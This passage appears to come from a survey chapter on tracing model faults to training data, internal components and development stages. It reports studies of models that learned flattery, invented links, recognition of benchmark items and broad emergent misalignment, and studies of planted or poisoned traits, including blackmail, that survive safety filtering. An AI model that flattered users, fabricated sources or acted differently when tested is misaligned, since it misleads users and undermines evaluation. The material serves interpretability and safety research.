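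Preference training made four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters less likely to refuse harmful requests. The largest model was trained on a different preference dataset from the others, Tulu 3. The models also refused harmless requests less often, so the training seems to have discouraged refusals in general.

The prompt-based version found stranger effects:

- **Invented links:** When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more links, almost all of them to pages that didn't exist.
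- **Flattery about physics:** The trained model praised users who sent pseudo-profound or nonsensical ideas about physics, where the earlier model had given a neutral, factual answer. Scores on general tests of flattery barely changed, so those tests would have missed it.
- **Odd fan fiction:** In one cluster, users asked for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The preferred responses wrote the scene in vivid detail, and the rejected ones politely declined. The trained model wrote such stories enthusiastically.
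- **Recognizing tests:** The trained model got better at naming the benchmark that a question came from, which could make its benchmark scores less trustworthy.

Ai2 (2026) accepts these findings about its own data in *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior*. It is more cautious about the weaker refusals, writing that Goodfire traced "part of" the change to pairs in Dolci. The article retells Goodfire's experiments and quotes the researchers, so it isn't an independent replication. It also promotes Ai2's policy of publishing its training data.

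### Four ways to intervene

Once developers know which concept they don't want to reward, they can intervene at four points:

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or only the words, that teach the concept.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "use emoji liberally". The instruction then accounts for the emoji, so the model has less to learn about using them unprompted. Developers leave the instruction out when the model goes into use.
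- Steering during training adds the concept's direction to the activations. The model then already tends to produce the behaviour, which reduces the pressure on its weights to change. Developers remove the added direction afterwards.
- Reward shaping corrects the loss, using a detector that scores how strongly each response shows the concept.

With reward shaping, the formula becomes:

loss = −log σ(β × Δ + λ × (preferred score − rejected score))

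The weight λ sets the strength of the correction. At the start of training, Δ is 0, and without the correction each pair influences the model in proportion to 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If the preferred response shows more of the unwanted concept and the added term is 2, this factor falls to 1 − σ(2) = 0.12. If the rejected response shows more of it and the term is −2, the factor rises to 0.88. Because pairs that discourage the concept now count for more than pairs that teach it, reward shaping can push a behaviour below its original level, whereas filtering can only stop the model from learning it. Reversing the sign of λ strengthens a behaviour instead.

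### Removing planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the interventions on five traits that they deliberately trained into a model: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding taking sides, and inserting the word "goblin" into responses, a habit that OpenAI's models had acquired. For each trait, they replaced about 5% of the preference pairs, or 13,680, with pairs in which only the preferred response showed the trait. They also rewrote 87,000 responses in the data for the previous training stage, because using preference training alone to instil a trait that the model almost never showed would have harmed its other abilities.

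The planted data produced the intended traits, and the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to a set of benchmark questions. The interventions substantially reduced the traits, though by different amounts. Filtering out individual words was the least reliable intervention, because a trait like overconfidence is spread over a whole response. It was better suited to the goblin mentions, which depend on one word.

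The paper's experiment is better evidence that the pipeline can fix a known fault than that it can find one, though Goodfire's announcement presents it as proof of both. To build the detectors, the team had a language model write examples of each trait, so they already knew what to look for. A stricter test would give the planted data to someone who didn't know the trait and see whether the trait ranked near the top of the list.

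### Which faults could the team repair?

The natural faults were harder to remove than the planted ones:

| Behaviour | Result of the best intervention |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Reward shaping largely repaired it and kept much of the gain in accuracy. |
| Inventing links | The number fell significantly, but not to the earlier level. |
| Flattery about physics | It fell on average, but not significantly. |
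| Odd fan fiction | It fell on average, but not significantly. |
| Naming the benchmark | It fell on average, but not significantly. |

For harmful requests, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals without making the models refuse harmless requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering at first weakened the refusal direction, so adding that direction to the finished model had less effect. Steering worked better when the team applied it to the rejected responses, many of which were refusals. Adding the refusal direction accounted for those refusals, so the model learned less from their rejection.

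The fan fiction persisted even after the team filtered out the matching pairs. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the data for the previous training stage. They think the model had already learned to write these stories, and that other pairs, perhaps ones rewarding fan fiction in general, strengthened the tendency. If so, the team couldn't have found the whole source by searching only the preference data.

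Concepts that occur together are also hard to separate. In another experiment, the team tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time: bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal lines or dashes. Reward shaping and filtering out words worked best overall, but every method also reduced habits it wasn't aimed at. Many of the detectors had apparently learned to recognize decorated text in general. Detectors based on single SAE latents had fewer side effects but reduced the target habit less, probably because one latent covers only some uses of bold.

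The model already flattered users a lot before preference training, and the pairs contained few clear examples of flattery outside the physics cluster. Reward shaping brought flattery back to roughly its earlier level, but increasing λ further only made the model less accurate.

### Reading the annotators' preferences

A simpler method describes people's preferences without examining the model that will be trained on them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) subtract the text embedding of one response from that of the other and train a small SAE on the differences. The SAE has 32 latents, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model describes each latent in words, and a second one checks the description against other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each latent changes a response's chance of being preferred, after accounting for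 length.

Applying the method to seven datasets showed that annotators' preferences conflict. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect found there. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may reward opposite behaviours.

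The 32 latents predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model trained to predict them. In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices. 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the latents active for that pair of responses, while 33% matched at least one of four random inactive latents. Movva and colleagues can't show that these features caused people's choices. They point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choices, so a correlation is enough to warn a developer.

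They also tried to fix the data by relabelling the harmful LMArena examples. This improved the safety score on RewardBench 2, a test of models that rate responses, by 37% without lowering overall performance. The method is an easy first check for broad preferences, but with 32 latents it would be unlikely to isolate something as rare as the fish stories.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general toolkit for describing text datasets with SAE latents. Bhalla and colleagues see testing their predictions with a full-scale training run as their advance over both works.

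### Traits that no single document shows

All these methods look for concepts that are visible in individual responses. A model trained on another model's responses can also pick up traits that its training texts don't obviously display. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (2026), describe earlier work in which censorship, negative emotion and a tendency to blackmail passed from one model to another this way, even after researchers had filtered out the documents that clearly showed the trait. (*why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examines possible reasons, such as examples too mild for a filter to catch.)

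Rosser and colleagues studied this problem using existing datasets of responses from teacher models, some poisoned with a planted trait and some clean. Their method, GradDiff, identified the trait without a description of it, so their test was closer to a blind one than the goblin experiment. However, a developer checking real data usually has no clean version to compare it with. Rosser and colleagues add that when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, simply asking a language model to judge each one can work well.

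The effect of an example can also depend on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, with an inoculation prompt stating that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% under the inoculation prompt but didn't change under an ordinary prompt.

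The proposed explanation is that in the poisoned data alone, the inoculation prompt and the task always appear together, so the model tends to link the bad behaviour to the task. Once clean examples are mixed in, the task also appears without the bad behaviour, so only the prompt predicts it and the prompt becomes a trigger. The result comes from small models and specially constructed datasets, but it means that a developer can't clear a batch of data by testing it alone and has to test the mixture that the model will be trained on.

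## Which parts of the model produce the error?

Training data can explain how a model learned to make an error. Each time the model makes that error, some of its components turn an input into the wrong output. Researchers look for these components by changing parts of the model and observing what happens to the output.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest change is ablation, which replaces a component's activations with zero (zero ablation) or with their average over many inputs (mean ablation). As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, ablation affects the model if the component carries any relevant information. If the invented X-ray classifier gets worse without a certain head, that head may have carried information about the marker, the lungs or just the brightness of the image.

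Activation patching narrows this down by using two inputs that differ in one respect. Suppose the classifier misses a clinic patient's pneumonia but flags the same X-ray once somebody pastes a marker into the corner. The developers can copy activations from the correct run into the failing one:

1. Run the classifier on the marked X-ray and save all its activations.
2. Run it on the original X-ray and note the pneumonia score.
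3. Run it on the original again, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
4. Compare the scores. If the score rises towards that of the marked X-ray, the component carries information about the marker.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next component.

In a language model, the two inputs are prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of copying activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language, but little about how it recalls the city. Researchers have used patching to find where models store facts, and to find heads and neurons said to carry gender bias.

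The direction of copying matters too. Suppose two heads both detect the marker, and the classifier raises its score if either one does. Copying either head's activations from the marked run into the unmarked one raises the score, which shows that both heads contribute. Copying either head's activations in the opposite direction leaves the score high, because the other head still detects the marker, so the experiment misses both. If the classifier raises its score only when both heads detect the marker, copying from the marked run misses them and copying from the unmarked run reveals them. A developer who copies in only one direction can therefore miss components that contribute to the error.

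Some models also have backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablating the original component showed only about 30% of its normal contribution.

A component's effect may also depend on other components. If patching a head raises a score by 0.5, it might not do so after a change to an earlier head. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally can't detect this. The paper's test changes the earlier head and then runs the model twice, once with the later head patched and once with its output held at the normal value. Kadu and colleagues tried this on two linked heads that help GPT-2 small identify which of two people received something. Changing the earlier head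 altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so the simpler measurement was about right in this case. They call the result exploratory.

### The cost of testing everything

Exact patching takes one run of the model for every component and every pair of inputs. That is easy for an image transformer with 144 heads. But *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations when the language model Chinchilla 70B processes a 1,024-token prompt. Testing them all at 1,000 runs per second would take a month for a single pair of prompts.

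One alternative is to ablate many components at once and work out afterwards how much each contributed. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) did this in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their main example was an image classifier with 22,720 filters, which are components that each detect a small visual pattern. For each test image, they ran the classifier 100,000 times, each time with a random 5% of the filters set to zero. They then used linear regression to give every filter a score, so that:

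output ≈ constant + sum of the scores of the filters left in place

The output is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. On new random sets of filters, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the classifier's actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for adding up the effects of ablating one filter at a time.

The two marker-detecting heads show why random ablation helps. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so testing them separately gives both a score of zero. If each trial ablates a random 5% of components, ablating the first head matters only in the 5% of trials that also ablate the second. The regression therefore gives each head about 5% of their joint effect. These scores are above zero, but their sum is still only about a tenth of the effect of ablating both, because a sum can't represent the fact that either head is enough without the other.

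Shah and colleagues tested the scores on a fault they introduced by adding a blue square to half of the aeroplane photos in a training set. The resulting classifier's accuracy fell from 89% to 37% when they put the square on test images. Using ten pairs of images with and without the square, they picked 25 components, about 1% of the total. Ablating these components raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one percentage point.

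The scores also helped with a more natural shortcut. On Waterbirds, ablating 210 filters raised accuracy for the worst-performing group of birds from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. But choosing the filters required 20 labelled examples from each group, so the developers already had to know which groups to compare. Shah and colleagues add that ablation is probably not the best way to edit a model, and whether knowing a component's location helps with editing at all is a separate question.

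### A shortcut using gradients

Running a model 100,000 times per input takes too much compute for most work on large language models, so researchers there have mostly turned to attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching. It covers every component with two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it to find the highest-scoring components, then checking those with real patching.

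Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), of OpenAI, adapted this method to sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They wanted to know which latents made a model give a particular bad response. An exact test would ablate each latent and measure how much less likely the response became, but their SAEs typically have two million latents, too many to ablate one by one.

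Their formula applies to one token of the prompt and uses these quantities:

- a is the model's list of activations at that token, in a middle layer.
- ā is the average of such lists over a large set of prompts.
- d is the latent's direction, a list of as many numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1.
- a·d is how far the activations extend along that direction. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. ā·d is the average value.
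- L is the loss on the completion, which rises as the completion becomes less likely.
- g is the gradient of L, the rate at which the loss rises as each activation increases.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Mean ablation replaces a·d with ā·d, so the value along the direction changes by −(a − ā)·d.
2. For each unit that this value increases, the loss changes by g·d. This is the slope.
3. If the slope stays the same over the whole distance, the loss changes by the slope times the distance:

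loss change ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Suppose that g·d = −0.4, a·d = 3 and ā·d = 0.5. The predicted change in the loss is −(−0.4) × (3 − 0.5) = 1.0. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the completion's probability, ablating the latent would make the completion about 2.7 times less likely, so the latent helped produce it.

A latent scores zero if it is unusually active but has no effect on the completion, or if it could have an effect but has its average value. But a latent can score highly for being unusually inactive. For example, with g·d = 0.4, a·d = 0.5 and ā·d = 3, the score is again 1.0. This latent would have made the bad completion less likely if it had been as active as usual.

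Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over all tokens of the prompt. They then calculate the same scores for an acceptable completion of that prompt and subtract them. This removes latents that matter equally to both completions, such as those for the topic. Finally, they average the differences over many pairs of completions.

### When the estimate is wrong

The formula is inaccurate when the slope changes between a·d and ā·d. If the slope in the example flattens steadily from −0.4 at a·d to 0 at ā·d, the average slope is −0.2, so the true rise in the loss is 0.5, half the estimate.

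The estimate can also be so low that it hides a component altogether. As with the fully bright marker, the slope can be zero even if ablation would have a large effect, and integrated gradients also solves the problem here. Kramár and colleagues found such underestimates in attention heads that already put nearly all their weight on one token. They also found components whose direct effect on the output is opposed by their effect through later layers. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the estimate far too low.

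Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by adding a term for how the slope changes:

corrected estimate = estimate + ½ × curvature × distance²

In the example, the slope changes by −0.16 per unit, so the added term is ½ × (−0.16) × 2.5² = −0.5. Adding it to the original estimate gives the right answer, 0.5. The reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the original estimate, which here is also 0.5. The estimate is safe to use when the score is near 0, but when the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

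The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network from the component onwards. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of the component's own activation function, the errors exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. Their method, applied in five smaller steps, reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

How much these errors matter depends on the model and the kind of component. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar (2025), in *RelP*, compared estimates with exact patching for the blocks of neurons that follow the attention heads in GPT-2 Large. Estimates from standard attribution patching had almost no correlation with the exact results (0.006). Replacing the gradients with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, the heat-map method from the horse study, raised the correlation to 0.956. The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution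 Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already used a version of the same shortcut to help repair a biased classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of the small language model Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier mostly learned gender.

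To find out what it relied on, the team estimated the effect of setting each SAE latent to zero, averaging the gradient over ten steps for accuracy. This gave 67 influential latents. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one most, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. One, for example, promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. They ablated these 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

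| Classifier | Predictions matching profession | Predictions matching gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The further training used the original one-sided data, yet the classifier did not go back to using gender. It performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, which the developers of a real system might not have.

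The repair depended on latents that people could understand. The team found almost none of the neurons interpretable, so nobody could judge which to remove. Even when the team used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for predicting gender, ablating them raised accuracy on profession to only 75.5%.

This was an unusually favourable case, with only two professions and one shortcut, which the researchers had built into the data. In a real system, a person would have to recognize an unfamiliar shortcut from a list of latents, and might discard useful latents by mistake. The SAEs also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut could be in the part they missed.

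Later work improved the method slightly but also questioned its reliability. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAE with specialized ones that capture rarer concepts, which raised accuracy on profession by another 1.7%. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* uses the example of gender and profession to explain why such repairs are fragile. Latents for these concepts might help a developer correct a bias, but only if they keep the same meaning in other contexts, and they often don't. The paper concludes that interventions on SAE latents are not yet reliable enough for debugging.

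### Two kinds of misbehaviour, one latent

OpenAI's latent attribution grew out of a study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad advice about one topic makes it behave maliciously on others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. From 2.1 million SAE latents, they selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most and steered the model with each. The latent that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, had the tenth-largest rise in activation.

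That approach needs two versions of the model, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't. It can also miss the cause, because training on bad advice may strongly activate latents that have nothing to do with the misbehavior. Latent attribution needs only the misbehaving model and some prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the two approaches in two case studies. The first used 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions and a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs of appropriate and undesirable completions and a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

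In each study, they took the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution and the 100 with the largest differences in activation. They then subtracted each latent's direction from the misbehaving model's activations, or added it to those of a well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. In both studies, the attribution list contained more latents that could reduce or induce the behaviour, and its latents had a larger effect on average. Many of them also had a larger effect than was typical when steering with random latents.

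The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. It also induced each behaviour most strongly, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Emotionally charged political arguments activated it most, and the words most closely linked to it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" latent.

This is good evidence that the latent can produce both behaviours, but weaker evidence that it explains the original failures. Steering with it made the model write violent and incendiary text, which a grader would probably mark as misaligned whatever had caused the original completions. The effect on validation is harder to dismiss, since angry rhetoric doesn't obviously involve agreeing with the user. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) applies a stricter standard, keeping only latents that increase misalignment in the original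 model when added and reduce it in the misaligned model when subtracted.

That standard would exclude some latents that matter. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupre la Tour looked at the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest is normally most active at the start of the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making them incoherent. But many of the latents that best repaired misaligned models did little to make the original model misaligned when suppressed. OpenAI describes them as protective, in contrast to latents that drive the misbehaviour.

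### Which data formed a component?

Once developers have found a component that contributes to an error, they may want to know which training data produced that component. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) adapt the influence function to answer this. They replace the loss on a test case with a score for how well the component performs its task, and they compute influence using only the component's parameters.

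The team applied this to induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B". The score for each head measured how strongly the head attended to the token after the earlier "A".

Chen and colleagues then retrained four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, through the period in which these heads form. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had no such effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows, and strings like "AczgAczgAczg", which a developer searching by topic would be unlikely to think of.

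The induction heads eventually formed whichever examples the team removed, and their final scores were similar. They developed to some extent even when the models learned from only 5% of the examples. The influential texts therefore changed how quickly the heads appeared, but the rest of the data was enough to produce them. If faulty components behave the same way, deleting the highest-scoring examples may only delay the fault. However, induction heads are useful in many kinds of text, so a component that serves a rare shortcut might depend more on particular examples.

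The method also works on neurons and SAE latents in principle, but the team's experiments on latents were preliminary. They inspected the highest-scoring texts for models with one and seven billion parameters, but did not retrain those models.

### Explanations of untrained networks

Methods for examining a model's internals can produce convincing results even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photos.

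The equivalent for AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper's main example uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. A probe on the language model BERT can tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but this doesn't show that BERT has learned to represent sentiment. Probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights did so well that none of the trained model's layers was significantly better. Random layers preserve much of the information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn from examples that "awful" suggests a negative review.

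The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomized networks and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If the real model beats each of 20 random networks, p = 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold. Only BERT's middle layers passed this test for identifying parts of speech, although other layers did better than guessing. Those other layers may still contain the information, but training may not have put it there.

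Comparing the trained model with a random network shows whether the result depends on anything the model learned. Huang's random sets of heads can't show this because they came from the same trained model. Weaker versions of this comparison re-randomize only some layers or shuffle the labels. They may be more practical for a chatbot, since one with fully random weights would not produce sensible completions to explain.

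Random networks don't solve the problem of several explanations fitting equally well. In the example of the two marker-detecting heads, suppose a developer tests an explanation by ablating everything it leaves out. The classifier would still respond to the marker with only the first head, only the second, or both, so three explanations pass. The two single-head explanations are the simplest, but the developer has no reason to prefer either. To decide, the developer can take an X-ray without a marker and give each head, in turn, the activations it would have if a marker were present. The score rises both times, so both heads belong in the explanation. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the possible explanations.

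### Planted behaviours can be too easy to find

Researchers also test these methods on models with a planted behaviour, known as model organisms. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that the results depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in models with about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

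They then tested whether various tools could identify the habit from the model's internals, using prompts unrelated to the habit. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With it, they identified the right habit 41.1% of the time on average. They also made "student" models by training a different base model on responses from a model with the habit. The students showed the habit about as often as their teachers, but the oracle's success rate on them fell to 16.3%.

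The most realistic of the seven training methods was also among the hardest for the tools. It planted the habit in the preference data that Ai2 had used to train its OLMo 2 model, instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. The oracle identified only 10.8% of these cases. No other method was consistently easy or hard. The order of difficulty changed with the habit, the base model and the tool, so a tool's score on one habit is a poor guide to its score on another. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the team left them out of the main results.

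These findings are a reason for caution about OpenAI's first case study, because its model became misaligned through a separate round of training on inaccurate health information. A fault that arises during ordinary training may leave a fainter trace. But the low success rates don't apply directly to latent attribution, because it starts from examples of the misbehaviour, whereas Szablewski and colleagues used the tools to look for an unknown habit. The study also doesn't show how well the tools would work on larger models or on harmful behaviours such as deception.

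## At which stage of development does a bias enter?

Training examples and model components can explain how a model comes to treat one group worse than another, but the cause may be a decision made before training. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two fictional colleagues. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds photos of women until she has equal numbers of women and men, and the detector improves. Her co-worker is building a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, and it rates women lower. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes. The smile detector's training data had included too few women, whereas the hiring model was trained on human ratings, and more ratings from the same source only repeated whatever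 prejudice they contained.

Bias can enter at several stages, and different evidence points to each:

| Stage | How a bias can enter | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | The data contain few members of one group. | The group's error rate falls when developers add more of its members. |
| Measuring | An instrument or a form is less accurate for one group. | At the same recorded value, a more accurate test gives different results for the two groups. |
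| Choosing a label | The label is a substitute for what the developers really want to predict. | The model predicts the label equally well for both groups, but people with the same score differ on a better measure of the real goal. |
| Cleaning data | A step drops or alters one group's records more often. | The gap shrinks when developers change that step and retrain. |
| Optimizing | Training lowers the average error, so the model mostly fits the majority. | A more flexible model, or more weight on the group's existing records, shrinks the gap. |
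| Using the model | The new users differ from the people in the data, or staff misread the output. | The gap is small in the original tests and large where the model is in use. |

Adding records from a group gives the model more examples to learn from, but it also gives that group more influence on the average error. An improvement therefore doesn't show whether the model had too few examples or training gave too little weight to the ones it had. Giving more weight to the existing records, without adding any, helps to separate the two explanations.

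A model can also have faults from several stages at once. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a review for clinicians, describes skin-disease classifiers that do worse on darker skin. Their training photos show mostly light skin, and the dermatologists who label such photos are also less accurate on darker skin. Adding photos of darker skin would fix the shortage but not the labeling errors. As an example of faulty measurement, the review gives pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. They miss dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in White ones, and any model that uses their readings inherits the error.

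*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains that a measurement can harm one group even if it is equally inaccurate for everyone. Random noise in an input weakens its apparent relationship with the outcome, so a line fitted to the data is too flat and pulls predictions towards the overall average. Suppose an illness has an average severity of 2 in a group that makes up 80% of patients and 7 in the other 20%, so the overall average is 3. If noise makes the line 20% too flat, the average prediction is 2.2 for the larger group, which is 0.2 too high, and 6.2 for the smaller group, which is 0.8 too low.

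Sometimes no stage is faulty, and the data accurately describe a world that people don't want a model to reproduce. In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should match that figure. Collecting better data wouldn't settle the question, because the answer depends on what people want from the search.

### Dividing a gap between groups

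Before looking for a cause, a developer can check how much of a gap comes from one group having more difficult cases. Suppose a model has these error rates:

| Group | Easy cases | Error on easy cases | Hard cases | Error on hard cases | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| B | 40% | 5% | 60% | 30% | 20% |

The gap is 12 percentage points. To find how much of it comes from the mix of cases, the developer can replace group A's mix with group B's and keep group A's error rates. The overall error rate becomes 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%, so the mix accounts for 6 points. Using group B's error rates as well raises the total to 20%, so the difference in error rates accounts for the other 6.

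The answer changes if the developer replaces the error rates first. Group A's error then rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, a rise of 2 points, and the mix explains the remaining 10. The two orders give different answers because 4 points of the gap occur only when group B has more hard cases and the model also does worse on them than on group A's hard cases. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 8 points to the mix and 4 to the error rates.

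These figures also depend on how the developer defines a hard case. Suppose some hard cases are moderate and others severe, and in both groups the model's error rate is 10% on moderate cases and 40% on severe ones. If a third of group A's hard cases are severe and two thirds of group B's are, their error rates on hard cases are 20% and 30%, as in the table. With this finer division, the mix of cases explains all 12 points. The gap could still be harmful, because the model would still fail group B more often, and group B might have more severe cases because its members have trouble getting to a doctor.

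### A drop in performance at a new site

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the same averaging to explain why a model does worse in a new place. It replaces distributions, such as the range of patients' ages or the way vital signs depend on age, rather than a mix of cases and a set of error rates. Each distribution's Shapley value is its share of the drop in performance. A large change in the data gets a value of zero if it doesn't affect the model's performance, and a change that helps the model gets a negative value.

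To calculate the shares, the developer needs to know how the model would perform if only some of the distributions changed. No real hospital provides data that differ in only those ways, so Zhang and colleagues simulate them by reweighting the old data. For example, if 20% of patients at the old site are over 70, compared with 40% at the new one, each older patient from the old site counts as 2 patients and each younger one as 0.75. For more complex distributions, they train a classifier to predict which site a patient comes from and calculate the weights from its probabilities.

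The method was tested on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on patients from four hospitals in the US Midwest and applied to patients from four in the South. Some of the older Midwestern patients had been removed so that one cause of the drop in performance was already known. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. Adding older patients to the Midwestern training data then shrank the drop in performance by 36.6%, which worked better than adding the 250 available Southern patients or training on those patients alone. The two percentages are encouragingly similar, but an attributed share doesn't predict how much a repair will help, because retraining changes the model as well as the data.

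The method requires a diagram of which variables cause which. Suppose an input and an outcome both have higher values at the new site. The change may have started with the input if the input causes the outcome, or with the outcome if the outcome causes the input, as an illness causes a symptom. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which both causal directions produce exactly the same drop in performance, so the developer has to learn the direction from another source. The old data also have to include every kind of case that occurs at the new site. If the invented X-ray classifier had learned only from the referral hospital, where every image has a marker, reweighting those images could not simulate a clinic without markers.

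### Bias, variance and noise

Another way to divide a gap is by the remedy that each part needs. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, imagine training a model many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. They split each group's error into three terms:

- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available inputs would make. To reduce it, developers have to measure something new about the people concerned.
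- **Bias**, in this statistical sense, is the error of the typical prediction across all the training runs, compared with the best possible one. It suggests that the model is too simple to fit the group, so the remedy is a more flexible model.
- **Variance** is the error that arises because individual training runs differ from the typical one. More training examples from the group reduce it.

The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these terms:

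gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

(For yes-or-no predictions, the variance term has a correction. When the typical prediction is wrong, a training run that departs from it is right, so that variation lowers the error.)

Suppose group A's 8% error consists of 5 points of noise, 1 of bias and 2 of variance, and group B's 20% consists of 8, 3 and 9. The 12-point gap then consists of 3 points of noise, 2 of bias and 7 of variance. Collecting more examples from group B could remove up to 7 points of the gap, and a more flexible model could remove up to 2. The 3 points of noise would remain unless the developers found a more informative input or made the predictions for group A worse, as many methods for making models fair do. Chen and colleagues argue that when better data could reduce the gap, worsening predictions for one group is hard to justify in medicine,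 where extra errors can kill.

In practice, developers can estimate variance by retraining on random samples of their data, but noise and bias are hard to tell apart when there are many inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how each group's error falls as the training set grows, and fit a curve:

error with n examples ≈ α × n^(−β) + δ

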